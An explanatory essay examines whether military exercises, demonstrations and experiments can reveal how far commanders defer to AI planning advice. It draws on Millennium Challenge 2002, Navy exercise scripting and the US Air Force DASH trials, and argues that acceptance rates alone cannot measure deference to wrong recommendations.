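# Can Military Exercises and Experiments Show How Commanders Will Trust AI in Combat?

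## What it means to trust AI advice, and when a test result carries over to combat

Command and control means directing military forces, which involves building a picture of the situation, planning, deciding and giving orders. Armed forces now do parts of this work with AI decision-support systems, which give commanders or their staff information, targets or plans that they may accept or reject. Some propose a course of action, which is a candidate plan for a military task, such as which aircraft strike which targets. Others fuse sensor data, track friendly and enemy units or help allocate supplies. Most are still in development, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), but Ukrainian, Israeli and American forces have used some in war.

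Militaries judge such software largely through exercises, demonstrations, survey experiments and simulator sessions. Suppose a division staff spends two weeks in an exercise with an AI planning tool, adopts nearly every plan it produces, and reports afterwards that it came to trust the tool. That may be no evidence of how the same staff would handle a bad plan in a war. The tool may have produced no bad plans during the exercise, in which case nobody saw how the staff handles one. Even if it did produce some, the staff was rested, had time to check them, and had no lives at stake.

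### Trust, reliance and two opposite errors

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) treats it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that trust matters most when the automation is too complex for its users to understand fully. Reliance is how a person behaves in response to the advice, and researchers measure it by counting the advice people accept and reject.

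Officers' trust in an AI tool can easily differ from their reliance on it. An officer who distrusts a targeting tool may follow it anyway, because the commander has ordered its use or because there is no time to do the work by hand. Another may rate the tool highly and still reject its plan. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on advice in the right cases. What officers say about their trust in a tool is therefore weak evidence of how they will use it.

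Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives civilian cases of each. Managers at the UK Post Office believed a faulty accounting system over substantial contrary evidence, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. A commander would make the first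 kind of error by striking a civilian convoy that the software had labeled hostile, and the second by leaving a flank unwatched because the software showed nothing there.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is good enough to accept. A commander who rejects all of it never acts on a machine's mistake, but gets no benefit from the machine either, and may replace a sound plan with a worse one. A military wants calibrated reliance, in which people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

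### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

Let *a* be the share of a tool's recommendations that are right. Let *R* be the share of right recommendations that the commander accepts, and *D* the share of wrong ones that the commander accepts. *D* is the deference rate, and it is the number that matters for the question about the bad plan. The overall acceptance rate *A* mixes the two:

A = a·R + (1 − a)·D

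The table compares four imaginary commanders using a tool that is right 95% of the time. In the last column, a decision is correct if the commander accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice.

| Commander | R | D | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Judges every case perfectly | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Rejects one plan in twenty at random | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
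| Suspicious of everything | 90% | 10% | 86% | 90% |

The perfect judge and the commander who rejects plans at random have the same acceptance rate. With this tool, a 95% acceptance rate is compatible with any deference rate *D* from 0 to 100%, because a drop in *R* from 100% to 94.7% is enough to offset the full rise in *D*. Readers therefore can't work out *D* from an exercise report that gives only the acceptance rate.

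The suspicious commander catches nine in ten bad plans but still makes more mistakes than the one who accepts everything, because good plans outnumber bad ones by nineteen to one and the suspicious commander wrongly rejects some of them. Whether this makes suspicion the worse policy depends on how serious each mistake is, which the formula ignores. Wrongly rejecting a good plan may mean an hour of replanning, while wrongly accepting a bad one may mean losing a company of soldiers. A commander who correctly rejects a bad plan also still has to find a good one.

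If none of the advice is wrong, *a* equals 1, the second term disappears and the event cannot measure *D*. With only a few errors, the estimate is still imprecise. If a staff receives ten wrong recommendations and rejects them all, its true deference rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming the ten cases are independent. A tool that errs once in twenty times would have to make about 200 recommendations to produce ten errors, which would take more than six months with a staff that plans one operation a day. It is therefore appealing for experimenters to plant errors, that is, to insert wrong recommendations without the participants' knowledge.

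An experiment on used-car prices illustrates the formula. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants whether the asking prices of cars were reasonable, and chose the listings so that the AI's advice was right on exactly 75% of them. One group of 60 saw only the AI's overall verdict. They accepted 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, or about 65% overall. Another group of 60 also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each verdict. They accepted 77.4% of the right advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice, or about 74% overall.

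Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% with the richer display, though both groups would have reached 75% by accepting all of the AI's advice. The people who saw the richer display also agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy alone would have made the display look like an improvement without showing this greater deference. The difference in deference between the two groups is too small to establish statistically by itself, but when Mishra and colleagues pooled all four of their groups, showing the separate verdicts cut the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = .040).

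The gain in accuracy also depended on how often the AI was right. Given the two groups' rates, the richer display helps only if the AI is right more than about 47% of the time. Below that level, the extra agreement does more harm than good. An enemy who feeds a military tool false data can push its accuracy below that level without the staff noticing, and a display that looked helpful in peacetime would then make the staff's decisions worse.

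Even this calculation assumes that *R* and *D* stay constant when the tool's accuracy changes, and they probably do not. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A tool that errs often therefore gives experimenters enough errors to count, but it also makes participants warier than they would be with a dependable tool in service.

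In the car study, participants who saw only the overall verdict rejected almost a third of the right advice and accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin hold that high automation bias requires low algorithm aversion, which is true of someone who accepts all advice but does not fit these participants. Even if a study finds that a staff is skeptical of good plans, the staff may still accept bad ones.

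The first of two remaining complications in measuring *D* is that people sometimes accept a wrong recommendation because they would have made the same mistake alone. Suppose a staff accepts 11 wrong plans out of 20, but had already settled on the same wrong answer in 8 of those cases. The deference rate is 55%, but the tool changed the staff's answer in only 3 of the 12 cases where it could have, or 25%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) handles this by recording people's first answers, keeping only the cases in which they disagreed with the AI, and computing acceptance separately for right and wrong advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a decision before showing the advice. When an exercise staff receives the AI's plan at the start of its planning, there is no independent first answer to record.

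The other complication is that someone must know which advice was wrong. In the car study, three automotive experts decided the right answer for each listing, but plans are harder to judge. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and the same can be true of a choice between two reasonable courses of action. An experimenter can avoid the problem by using errors that nobody would defend afterwards, such as a route over a destroyed bridge or a strike by aircraft without the fuel to return. But the study then measures deference to blatant errors and may miss deference to subtle ones.

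Finally, the formula covers only advice that the tool gives. It does not count errors of omission, because a staff cannot accept or reject a warning it never received. To count those errors, an experimenter has to plant threats that the tool will miss and see whether anybody finds them.

### Exercises, demonstrations, experiments and tests

Press releases use these words loosely, but they refer to events with different purposes, and few of those purposes call for wrong advice.

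An exercise trains a unit. The US military's definition of a field exercise, reproduced in the National Academies' *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004), requires only one side's troops to be present; the other side "may be imaginary or in outline". *The Exercise-Experiment (E-E)* (Vogt, Huisingh and Zimmerman, 2021), written after the US Army tried to run an exercise and an experiment together in Japan in 2019, compares exercises with experiments. It sums up the philosophy of an exercise as "must not fail" and that of an experiment as "safe to fail". When a unit goes off course in an exercise, the controllers nudge it back and carry on, since stopping to replay the action would spoil the training. Experimenters want the replay because they need to compare outcomes. Exercises also rely mainly on the impressions of expert observers, while experimenters plan in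 advance what data to collect.

According to *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition school, a demonstration shows whether a prototype can do what its makers built it to do. In American usage, a test is part of buying equipment and measures how well a design has succeeded. If testers found that a planning tool is right 95% of the time, they would have a value for *a* but not for *R* or *D*.

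In an experiment, someone deliberately varies one thing to see what happens to another. The military uses the term more broadly, and the fullest guide to that usage is *Code of Best Practice Experimentation* (2002), which David Alberts and Richard Hayes edited for the Pentagon's Command and Control Research Program. They distinguish three uses of experiments.

Discovery experiments give users something new to see what they do with it. When satellite navigation was new, a US Marine battalion reportedly received the equipment, had a few days to decide how to use it, and then went through its standard desert exercise. Because the Marines already knew how battalions performed in that exercise, they could see what difference the equipment made. These experiments produce ideas worth checking, but they usually have too few trials and too little control to establish causes.

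A hypothesis-testing experiment changes one factor, holds others constant and compares the result with a baseline. Alberts and Hayes give an example from a program on command-post displays: *if* officers see tailored visualizations, *then* they will understand the situation better than officers who see standard military maps, *under the conditions that* both groups get the same underlying information, have at least ten years' service and have limited time. A hypothesis about deference can take the same form. If staffs receive flawed plans labeled as an AI system's, then they will accept more of them than staffs who receive identical plans labeled as a human planner's, given equal time and equal access to the raw data. Without the comparison group, a high acceptance rate might mean only that tired officers accept any plan.

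Demonstration experiments recreate a known truth, much as high-school students repeat a chemistry experiment whose result is already in the textbook. The organizers pick established technology and arrange the scenario and participants so that it works well. Alberts and Hayes write that such events, run under "carefully orchestrated conditions", are meant to show existing knowledge to people who lack it, not to generate new knowledge. They also report that the Defense Department has more than once moved a capability from a demonstration into a very different setting, where it failed because nobody had adapted it. Pentagon slides that the defense industry association NDIA (2016) published fourteen years later list the same three categories of experiment, with "recreate known truth" beside demonstrations.

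Demonstrations are legitimate, and an audience of generals can learn from one that software produces workable plans faster than a human staff does. But a staff that accepts those plans is accepting advice the organizers had good reason to expect would be right, so its acceptance is evidence about *R*. Making the exercise larger does not solve the problem either. The CCRP code describes Millennium Challenge 2002 as too large and complex to separate causes from effects.

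### Four requirements for a valid experiment

Two properties determine how far any of these events can support a conclusion about combat. Internal validity is how well a study shows that its treatment, and nothing else, caused the result. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, settings, tools and times, which here means commanders in combat. In *A Framework for Understanding Experiments*, Kass drew on his years as a test officer and analyst for the US Army to turn these ideas into four requirements for military use.

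He explains them with a two-day sensor trial. A unit hunts for targets with its current sensors on the first day and new ones on the second, and the experimenters compare the percentage of targets it detects each day.

The unit must be able to use the new capability. If the sensors break down or the operators haven't been trained on them, the trial shows nothing about what the sensors can do. Kass calls it almost a truism that the main lesson of most military experiments is that the new capability was not ready.

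Experimenters must be able to detect a change. Varying weather, inconsistent data collectors or too few targets can hide a real improvement.

Experimenters must be able to isolate the reason for a change. If detections rise on the second day, the new sensors may be better, or the operators may have learned from the first day where targets tend to hide. *Framework For Understanding Experiment Design Validity* (Kass, 2009) gives an example in which old and new equipment are equally good, but practice alone raises a unit's daily score from 1 on Monday to 2, 3 and 4 on the following days. If the unit uses the old equipment on Monday and Tuesday and the new on Wednesday and Thursday, the old totals 3 and the new totals 7, so the new equipment looks more than twice as good. Alternating the two day by day gives totals of 4 and 6. Using them in the order old, new, new, old gives 5 and 5, which correctly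 shows no difference between them.

Experimenters must also be able to relate the results to actual operations. That takes realistic scenarios, an enemy who reacts, and ordinary units as participants. Kass warns against the "golden crew", a team with far more training than the units that will later use the equipment. The 2019 event in Japan had a related problem. According to Vogt and colleagues, the unit at the center of the experiment had about half its people and almost none of its equipment, and planners had to fill the gaps from across the Army.

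All four requirements apply to a study of deference, with some changes. One of the threats on Kass's list is a scenario that gives a capability no opportunity to perform. If the tool makes no errors, the experiment cannot show whether a staff would catch them. Another threat is a measure that does not respond to the thing under study, and the acceptance rate is such a measure. Learning is harder to cancel out than it was with the sensors. A staff that catches the tool in a serious mistake may check everything from then on, and changing the order of the days will not undo that. Experimenters can instead give different versions of the tool to different staffs, but they then need more staffs and must make sure that one staff is not simply better than another.

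Kass's central claim is that no single event can satisfy all four requirements, because measures that serve one work against the others. Precise measurement requires many trials under similar conditions, but a staff that fights the same battle ten times learns the scenario, an advantage no commander has in war. Free play, in which the opposing side may choose its own actions and may win, makes an event more like war. But it also makes each run different, so if one staff accepts a bad plan and another does not, the cause could be the tool, the enemy's moves or chance.

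The common types of military experiment fall at different points along this trade-off. In a pure computer simulation, experimenters can rerun one battle hundreds of times and change a single factor, but no person decides whether to believe the software. When a real staff commands simulated forces, people do make that decision, but results vary more between runs, and people often play differently against a computer than against a human opponent. In a wargame, staffs plan against a thinking enemy, but two plays of the same campaign differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why the outcome changed. Field experiments come closest to operations but seldom include more than a few trials. Kass recommends running several kinds of experiment so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others.

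For large exercises, he advises choosing the scenario in which the new capability has its best chance to succeed. Equipment rarely performs as well in the field as in simulation, he reasons, and if it fails under favorable conditions it will most likely fail under worse ones. This reasoning is sound for failures but not for successes, since success in a favorable scenario is weak evidence of success in an unfavorable one. It also applies to deference if "favorable" means conditions that help officers catch errors, such as a rested staff, plenty of time and good independent information. If officers accept a plainly bad plan under those conditions, there is serious reason to worry about combat, although the higher stakes of war might lead some of them to check more carefully. If they reject it, they have shown only that they can catch the error when they have the time and information to look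 for it.

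## Scripted exercises and Millennium Challenge 2002

An AI planning tool can make serious mistakes in an exercise without consequences for the staff using it, because the exercise's controllers may rescue their side. Controllers often have sound practical reasons to do so. The best-documented case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American event that included a forerunner of today's decision-support systems. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who played the enemy commander, recorded how the controllers kept the American side on course in a secret memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002).

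### How controllers steer an exercise

In a scripted exercise, planners fix the main events beforehand and participants may not depart from them, as Dunnigan explains in *U.S. Navy Runs From Reality* (2008). Planners record the events in a master scenario events list. A control group, often called the white cell, watches both sides and decides which events go ahead. In Millennium Challenge, for example, event 12468 had terrorists shoot down a civilian airliner in American military service. The control group refused it because the computer processing the American deployment was short of memory, so nobody could stop or change its run.

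Controllers also adjudicate, or rule on the result of each action. A computer model may calculate how many missiles hit a ship and how much damage they do, but the controllers can overrule its results. They also set limits on the opposing force, such as which weapons it may use and at what hours.

Controllers' rulings can assume what an exercise is supposed to test. In Unified Vision 2001, a forerunner of Millennium Challenge 2002, controllers told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, reports in *Millennium Challenge* that the American commander had never known where the missiles were. The controllers had assumed that future American sensors would find them. The organizers then reported to Congress that the event had corroborated their ideas.

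### A fleet sunk and refloated

Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed ways for the American services to fight together, ran Millennium Challenge from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Congress had ordered it to combine computer simulation with live troops. About 13,500 people took part at 17 simulation sites and nine live sites. The scenario was set in 2007 and pitted an American "blue" team of 350 against a "red" team of 90, which most people took to represent Iraq or Iran.

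The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that a well-informed, closely networked force could end a war quickly by striking what the enemy's leaders most valued instead of wearing down their army. The information was to come from an "operational net assessment", a database on the enemy's forces, politics and economy that linked possible American actions to their likely effects. People compiled it largely by hand, but its aim was close to that of AI planning software. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a Pentagon press briefing, Maj. Gen. Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, recalled that two years earlier he had imagined putting a problem into a "smart box" and having courses of action come out the other side.

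The Pentagon released a redacted version of Van Riper's memo only after an eleven-year effort by the researcher Nate Jones (*Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare*, National Security Archive, 2024). Van Riper was a party to the dispute. He also could not see the blue side's data during the event, so his judgments of blue's thinking are partly guesswork. His account of what the controllers did is better supported, because he reproduces their rules and messages.

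He begins with the command's own analysis plan, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not include rejecting it. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, wrote up the results in *Millennium Challenge 2002* and sorted the main ideas into those that deserved investment now and those that needed refinement. Cash told reporters that he worked hard to make concepts fail and that some never recovered. That may be true of the smaller experiments that came before, but neither the plan nor Myers's sorting had a category for concepts that should be rejected.

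Before the first day, the controllers limited red by skipping 17 days of the scenario, during which blue's ships and advance units reached the Gulf unopposed. Red had wanted to use those days to lay mines and fire missiles from unidentified merchant ships. Once play began, red could not start any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because the command lacked the staff to run blue's side of the simulation around the clock. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, but Van Riper reproduces a revised rule for land forces under which red would not initiate combat "but Blue may".

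Red attacked anyway, during the permitted hours. Blue had sent an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, and Van Riper had twice tried and failed to open talks. When a second group of American amphibious ships came through the straits that morning, he concluded he had to attack first. He fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats loaded with explosives. According to Zenko, the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes.

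The controllers ruled that it had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper calls this figure "re-engineered". He says the controllers worked backward from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". He adds that similar gaps between the simulation's results and the controllers' rulings continued until the exercise ended, including for air and land forces.

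On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders for red's operations to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Blue had not yet weakened red's defenses enough for its paratroopers and Marines to land, and the real troops due to practice the landing could not wait. A controller's message that afternoon listed red's surviving air-defense and coastal missile units and noted which were "illuminating", meaning their radars were on and blue could find them. The units were to "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes". If the strikes did not clear the way, the controllers would turn off the remaining units. Van Riper told his team to obey the chief of staff and stepped down to the role of adviser.

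He had also planned to use nerve gas if blue invaded the mainland. The director refused to allow it, saying that it did not fit the character written for the red commander. When the chief of staff asked again on 1 August, the controllers said instead that blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise.

### The command's defense

Nextgov (2002) reported that Gen. Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that people may adjust an experiment to see what results, whereas an exercise is closer to free play. Gen. Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, made the same distinction. Vogt and colleagues draw nearly the opposite one, in which controllers keep an exercise on course but let an experiment fail. Kernan's distinction is also hard to reconcile with his promise just before the event that it was "free play" and that the opposing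 force "has the ability to win here". In September he told reporters he wished he had not used the phrase "free play".

Kernan's practical arguments are better. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the war in Afghanistan needed them. If red had contaminated the landing zone with persistent chemicals, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the event had no time to wait and no spare training area. Similarly, if the destroyed fleet had stayed out of play, soldiers and Marines who had left their normal training would have had no landing to carry out.

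He also argued that the sinking was partly an artifact. The live ships had to stay in approved lanes near the coast, and the simulation placed their virtual counterparts there too, although the Navy would normally fight from over the horizon. Controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defenses because they had begun shooting at commercial traffic. These are serious objections to treating the result as a forecast. The memo does include a partial check on a related flaw, which had prevented blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired Navy officer recalculated the losses without any hits from those missiles and found that one fewer ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have been lost. His recalculation did not account for the fleet's position or the disabled defenses.

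Vice Adm. Marty Mayer, one of the coordinators, denied that "the books were cooked" (Taipei Times, 2002). But U.S. Joint Forces Command's 752-page final report, which stayed out of public view for years, acknowledged that the opposing force's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" (quoted in Zenko). The report added that the scripting ensured a blue victory. Yet in its summary of the event, the command called it the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". According to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the report described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

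Zenko writes that officials told the press that all 11 major concepts had been validated. At the September briefing, however, Kernan said that only two of the four main ones were ready to go forward. Operational net assessment was one of the two he held back, and he said its supporting tools "are not there yet".

An opinion article in The Hill distinguishes two decisions that are often treated as one: resetting the game after the sinking and changing the rules against red. Resetting made sense because it let the organizers try again, but changing the rules did not, because the second attempt was no longer a test against a competent enemy. The fixed landing time explains some of the rule changes, but not those that continued after the landing.

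### How scripting protected the staff's picture of the enemy

The surprise attack was the only time a mistaken picture of the enemy did blue serious harm. Blue's own intelligence contained warning signs. According to an earlier American assessment, groups of red aircraft seen flying over water were training to hit a valuable American ship with many weapons at nearly the same moment. On 26 July red rehearsed the attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Van Riper saw no reaction from blue.

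The net assessment "was supposed to allow us to see all, know all", Cash said, and "obviously, it failed". He said the staff had no idea an attack was coming, but their commander, Lt. Gen. B. B. Bell, did. Bell had been talking with other commanders over the new communications network, and his staff's recommendations did not match his gut feeling. If Cash was right, Bell had good reason to doubt the system's picture. But Cash was recalling this afterward, from a position where he could see both sides' plans. Bell's doubts did not save the fleet, and nobody seems to have recorded what he did about them. The staff may also have had little choice but to rely on the assessment, since the experimenters had told them to use it.

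After 29 July, the staff's mistakes mostly stopped having consequences. Blue wanted to kill the red general but could not find him with its own sensors in the simulation. From 5 August, the controllers scripted his location each day, until blue's special forces killed him on schedule on 9 August. Blue also planned to take four disputed islands but found it could not gather enough force, so the controllers had red's troops on two of them surrender.

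In one episode, the controllers' ruling made a bad decision look like a good one. On 5 August blue bombed a chemical weapons site to spare its own troops a ground assault. The controllers ruled that there were no casualties and that the bombs had worked perfectly. Kernan and Cash later described what appears to be the same strike as a serious mistake, because the staff had misjudged what was stored there and the bombing would have spread the chemicals and killed civilians. Van Riper attributes the decision to the task force commander, while Kernan said that it never went higher than the specialist who chose the weapon.

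Blue also planned a raid on a terrorist group, which Bell presented at a review on 1 August as evidence that the net assessment could allow commanders to replace a large attack with a small one. According to Van Riper, the information for the raid had come directly from a special operations cell within the control group, not from the assessment, and the organizers "reversed-engineered" a link to the database afterward. Cash seems to have been describing this raid when he told reporters in September that the net assessment had led a reluctant commander to send a small force instead of a large one.

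A deference rate calculated from these records would be wrong. If the controllers' rulings decide which advice was bad, the chemical strike counts as good advice rightly accepted and the raid as a success for the system. The tool then looks more accurate than it was, and the data omit the staff's acceptance of its errors. The same could happen in the AI planning trials of 2025 and 2026 if the organizers scored plans by adjudicated results.

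The effect on the staff's confidence is harder to establish, because no published questionnaire measured it. Officers whose plans kept working would naturally trust the process that produced them, and they saw little evidence against it. The sinking, by contrast, left a lasting impression on Bell. He called it "a disaster, from which we all learned a great lesson", became a strong advocate of opposing forces that think for themselves, and estimated that he later set up at least 20 such teams. Zenko concludes that the event was useful after all, largely because of its effect on the people who lost.

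### What scripting is good for

Live exercises put real people near aircraft, ships and weapons, so safety requires some control over what happens. Kernan pointed out that every exercise he had known had areas where troops could not fire and hours when they could not use certain equipment. Scripting also protects training time. A parachute unit that flies across the country to practice a landing gains nothing if its supporting fleet has already been sunk in the simulation.

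Scripts also make trials repeatable, which free play does not, and repeatability is one side of the trade-off that Kass describes. At the Army's National Training Center in California, which Cash had once commanded, the soldiers of the opposing force act freely, but their commander must create set conditions so that each visiting unit faces a comparable test. An experimenter studying deference would also want comparable tests. To give ten staffs the same flawed plan at the same point in a battle, someone has to script the battle up to that point.

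It therefore matters which part of an exercise the controllers script. They can fix what a staff sees and what advice it receives, and still let its decisions determine the results. For example, a staff that routes its trucks over a destroyed bridge would lose a day, and the next staff would face the same choice. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers increasingly fixed the results. Letting results stand is easier in a simulation, where, as Kernan said, organizers can stop, reset and run the action again without wasting the time of thousands of troops.

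### Scripted training in the fleet

Millennium Challenge was unusual in its size and publicity, but perhaps not in its methods. Captain Dale Rielage, the intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, wrote *An Open Letter to the U.S. Navy from Red* (Proceedings, 2017) in the voice of the Navy's regular exercise opponent. Dmitry Filipoff, a writer on naval affairs, wrote the longest critique that builds on this letter. His *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 1* quotes Rielage's view that the Navy repeats the Millennium Challenge experience "on a smaller scale multiple times each year".

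Filipoff argues that for years the outcomes of most Navy exercises were known beforehand and that the opposing force usually had to lose. Much of this happened without orders from a control group. Rielage reported that players on the opposing side had learned to restrain themselves, and that at one advanced event they thought part of their job was not to annoy the senior admiral present. Ships practiced one skill at a time, such as hunting submarines or defending against aircraft, though an enemy would attack in several ways at once.

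Filipoff attributes this mostly to time pressure. Crews had to pass hundreds of events to earn the certificates they needed before deploying. A hard exercise that a crew might fail requires a long review and a second attempt, while a scripted one finishes on schedule. He accepts scripts as a first step toward harder training, but says the harder training seldom came.

Filipoff's *A Fleet Adrift*, a later version of the argument, says the Navy also tested new concepts at sea in a single "validation" event designed to prove them right. He contrasts this with the Army's training center and the Air Force's Red Flag exercises, where full-time opposing units often inflict heavy losses. He adds that the Navy's own wargames were harsher than its exercises, and that the fleet often lost many ships in them. His evidence comes mainly from officers' articles and official reviews. He doesn't count how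 many exercises the opposing force won, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

The closest thing to an official response supports much of the criticism. Admiral Scott Swift, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Fleet Problems Offer Opportunities* (2018) that his forces had never practiced certain critical tasks together against a realistic, free-playing enemy. He had wanted to add free play to the normal training schedule, but some officers feared that units would lose their certification, and others thought it unfair to units that were not yet certified. His staff proposed running the new exercises after ships had deployed, when the results could no longer affect certification.

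In these Fleet Problems, a commander receives a mission and has to devise the plan. A carrier group ordered to strike a target in waters full of submarines, for example, loses if it fails to make the strike, even if it destroys every submarine and suffers no losses. Swift told commanders that he expected them to fail. In one exercise, an entire carrier group played the enemy. Fleet Problems have not replaced ordinary training, and according to an article the U.S. Naval Institute published in 2023, they could not keep pace with the Navy's needs. Filipoff was unsure whether the Navy had become any more willing to let the opposing force win.

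Swift gives an example of what free play can expose. His staff was planning an exercise around an important tactic that the fleet routinely used in exercises and assumed it could carry out in war. An officer said, "Sir, you know we can't actually do that." Some in the room nodded, while others plainly thought they could. Swift made the tactic the subject of a Fleet Problem, in which the fleet tried it against an enemy that could fight back. The fleet found that its doctrine in one area had removed the means to carry out key tactics in another.

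## Demonstrations of AI planning tools under friendly conditions

The US Air Force ran three trials of AI planning tools in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), and continued the series in 2026. Its evaluators appear to have scored the plans directly, which avoids the distortion that controllers' rulings caused in Millennium Challenge. But calculating a deference rate also requires a record of which bad plans the operators chose, and the Air Force does not appear to have published such a record.

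### Matching weapons to targets in DASH 2

DASH 2 took place in July 2025 at the 805th Combat Training Squadron's unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. The operators were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers each had two weeks to write software for one task, choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. The Air Force kept the companies' names secret.

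The most detailed account is DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, by a reporter who watched part of the event. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explained that a single target may need a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. Finding all of these by hand is slow. The scenario also included Army missile-defense batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber units, which several battle managers found hard to work with.

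The developers first watched crews do the job without software. They then tried their tools in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the battle managers and improving the code in response to their comments. When a task arrived, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, and the reasons made the battle managers more confident. That added confidence could be a problem, because in the car-price experiment, people who saw the richer display also agreed with the AI more when it was wrong.

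This arrangement suits software development but is less suited to studying how people handle bad advice, because an operator who doubted a recommendation could often ask the tool's programmer about it.

In September, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that leads the trials, told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds. The human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced 400 times as many plans per minute. But Claude said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

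The errors were subtle. Claude gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. An operator who knows the weapon and has seen the forecast would probably catch this, but one who has never used the weapon or has several other tasks waiting might not.

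The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more favorable. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and says that a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude's remarks and the official claim can both be true. If the human crews also got about 30% of their plans wrong, a tool with the same error rate would match them while still producing many bad plans. The Air Force did not give the human error rate for DASH 2.

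Even when error rates are equal, producing more solutions means producing more invalid ones. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 per problem would not work. The tools ranked their solutions, and operators would mostly look at the ones near the top, so the error rate among the top few matters most. The published figures do not separate the top few from the rest.

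### Whole plans in DASH 3

DASH 3, in September 2025, moved from choosing weapons to writing courses of action. Seven teams again built the software, and British and Canadian operators worked alongside the Americans. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software produced plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". Operators working without the software took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

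Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, offered several cautions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems included investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, one hour to solve the problems, and unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they normally use. Under pressure they forgot or misremembered the new material, while the best software kept all of it. They would probably have scored higher than 48% on familiar tasks.

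To prepare, the company behind the best tool had also standardized all the data in the briefing package, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A staff at war might not have the people or the time to do that work.

The 97% also belongs to the best of several tools, while the 48% appears to describe all the human crews. Picking the best score exaggerates quality even when the tools are equally good. Suppose seven tools each produce valid plans 85% of the time, and evaluators score 30 plans from each. By chance alone, the best of the seven will score about 93% on average. With 300 plans from each tool, the exaggeration shrinks to about three percentage points, but the Air Force did not say how many plans it scored. A fairer comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best tool against the best crew.

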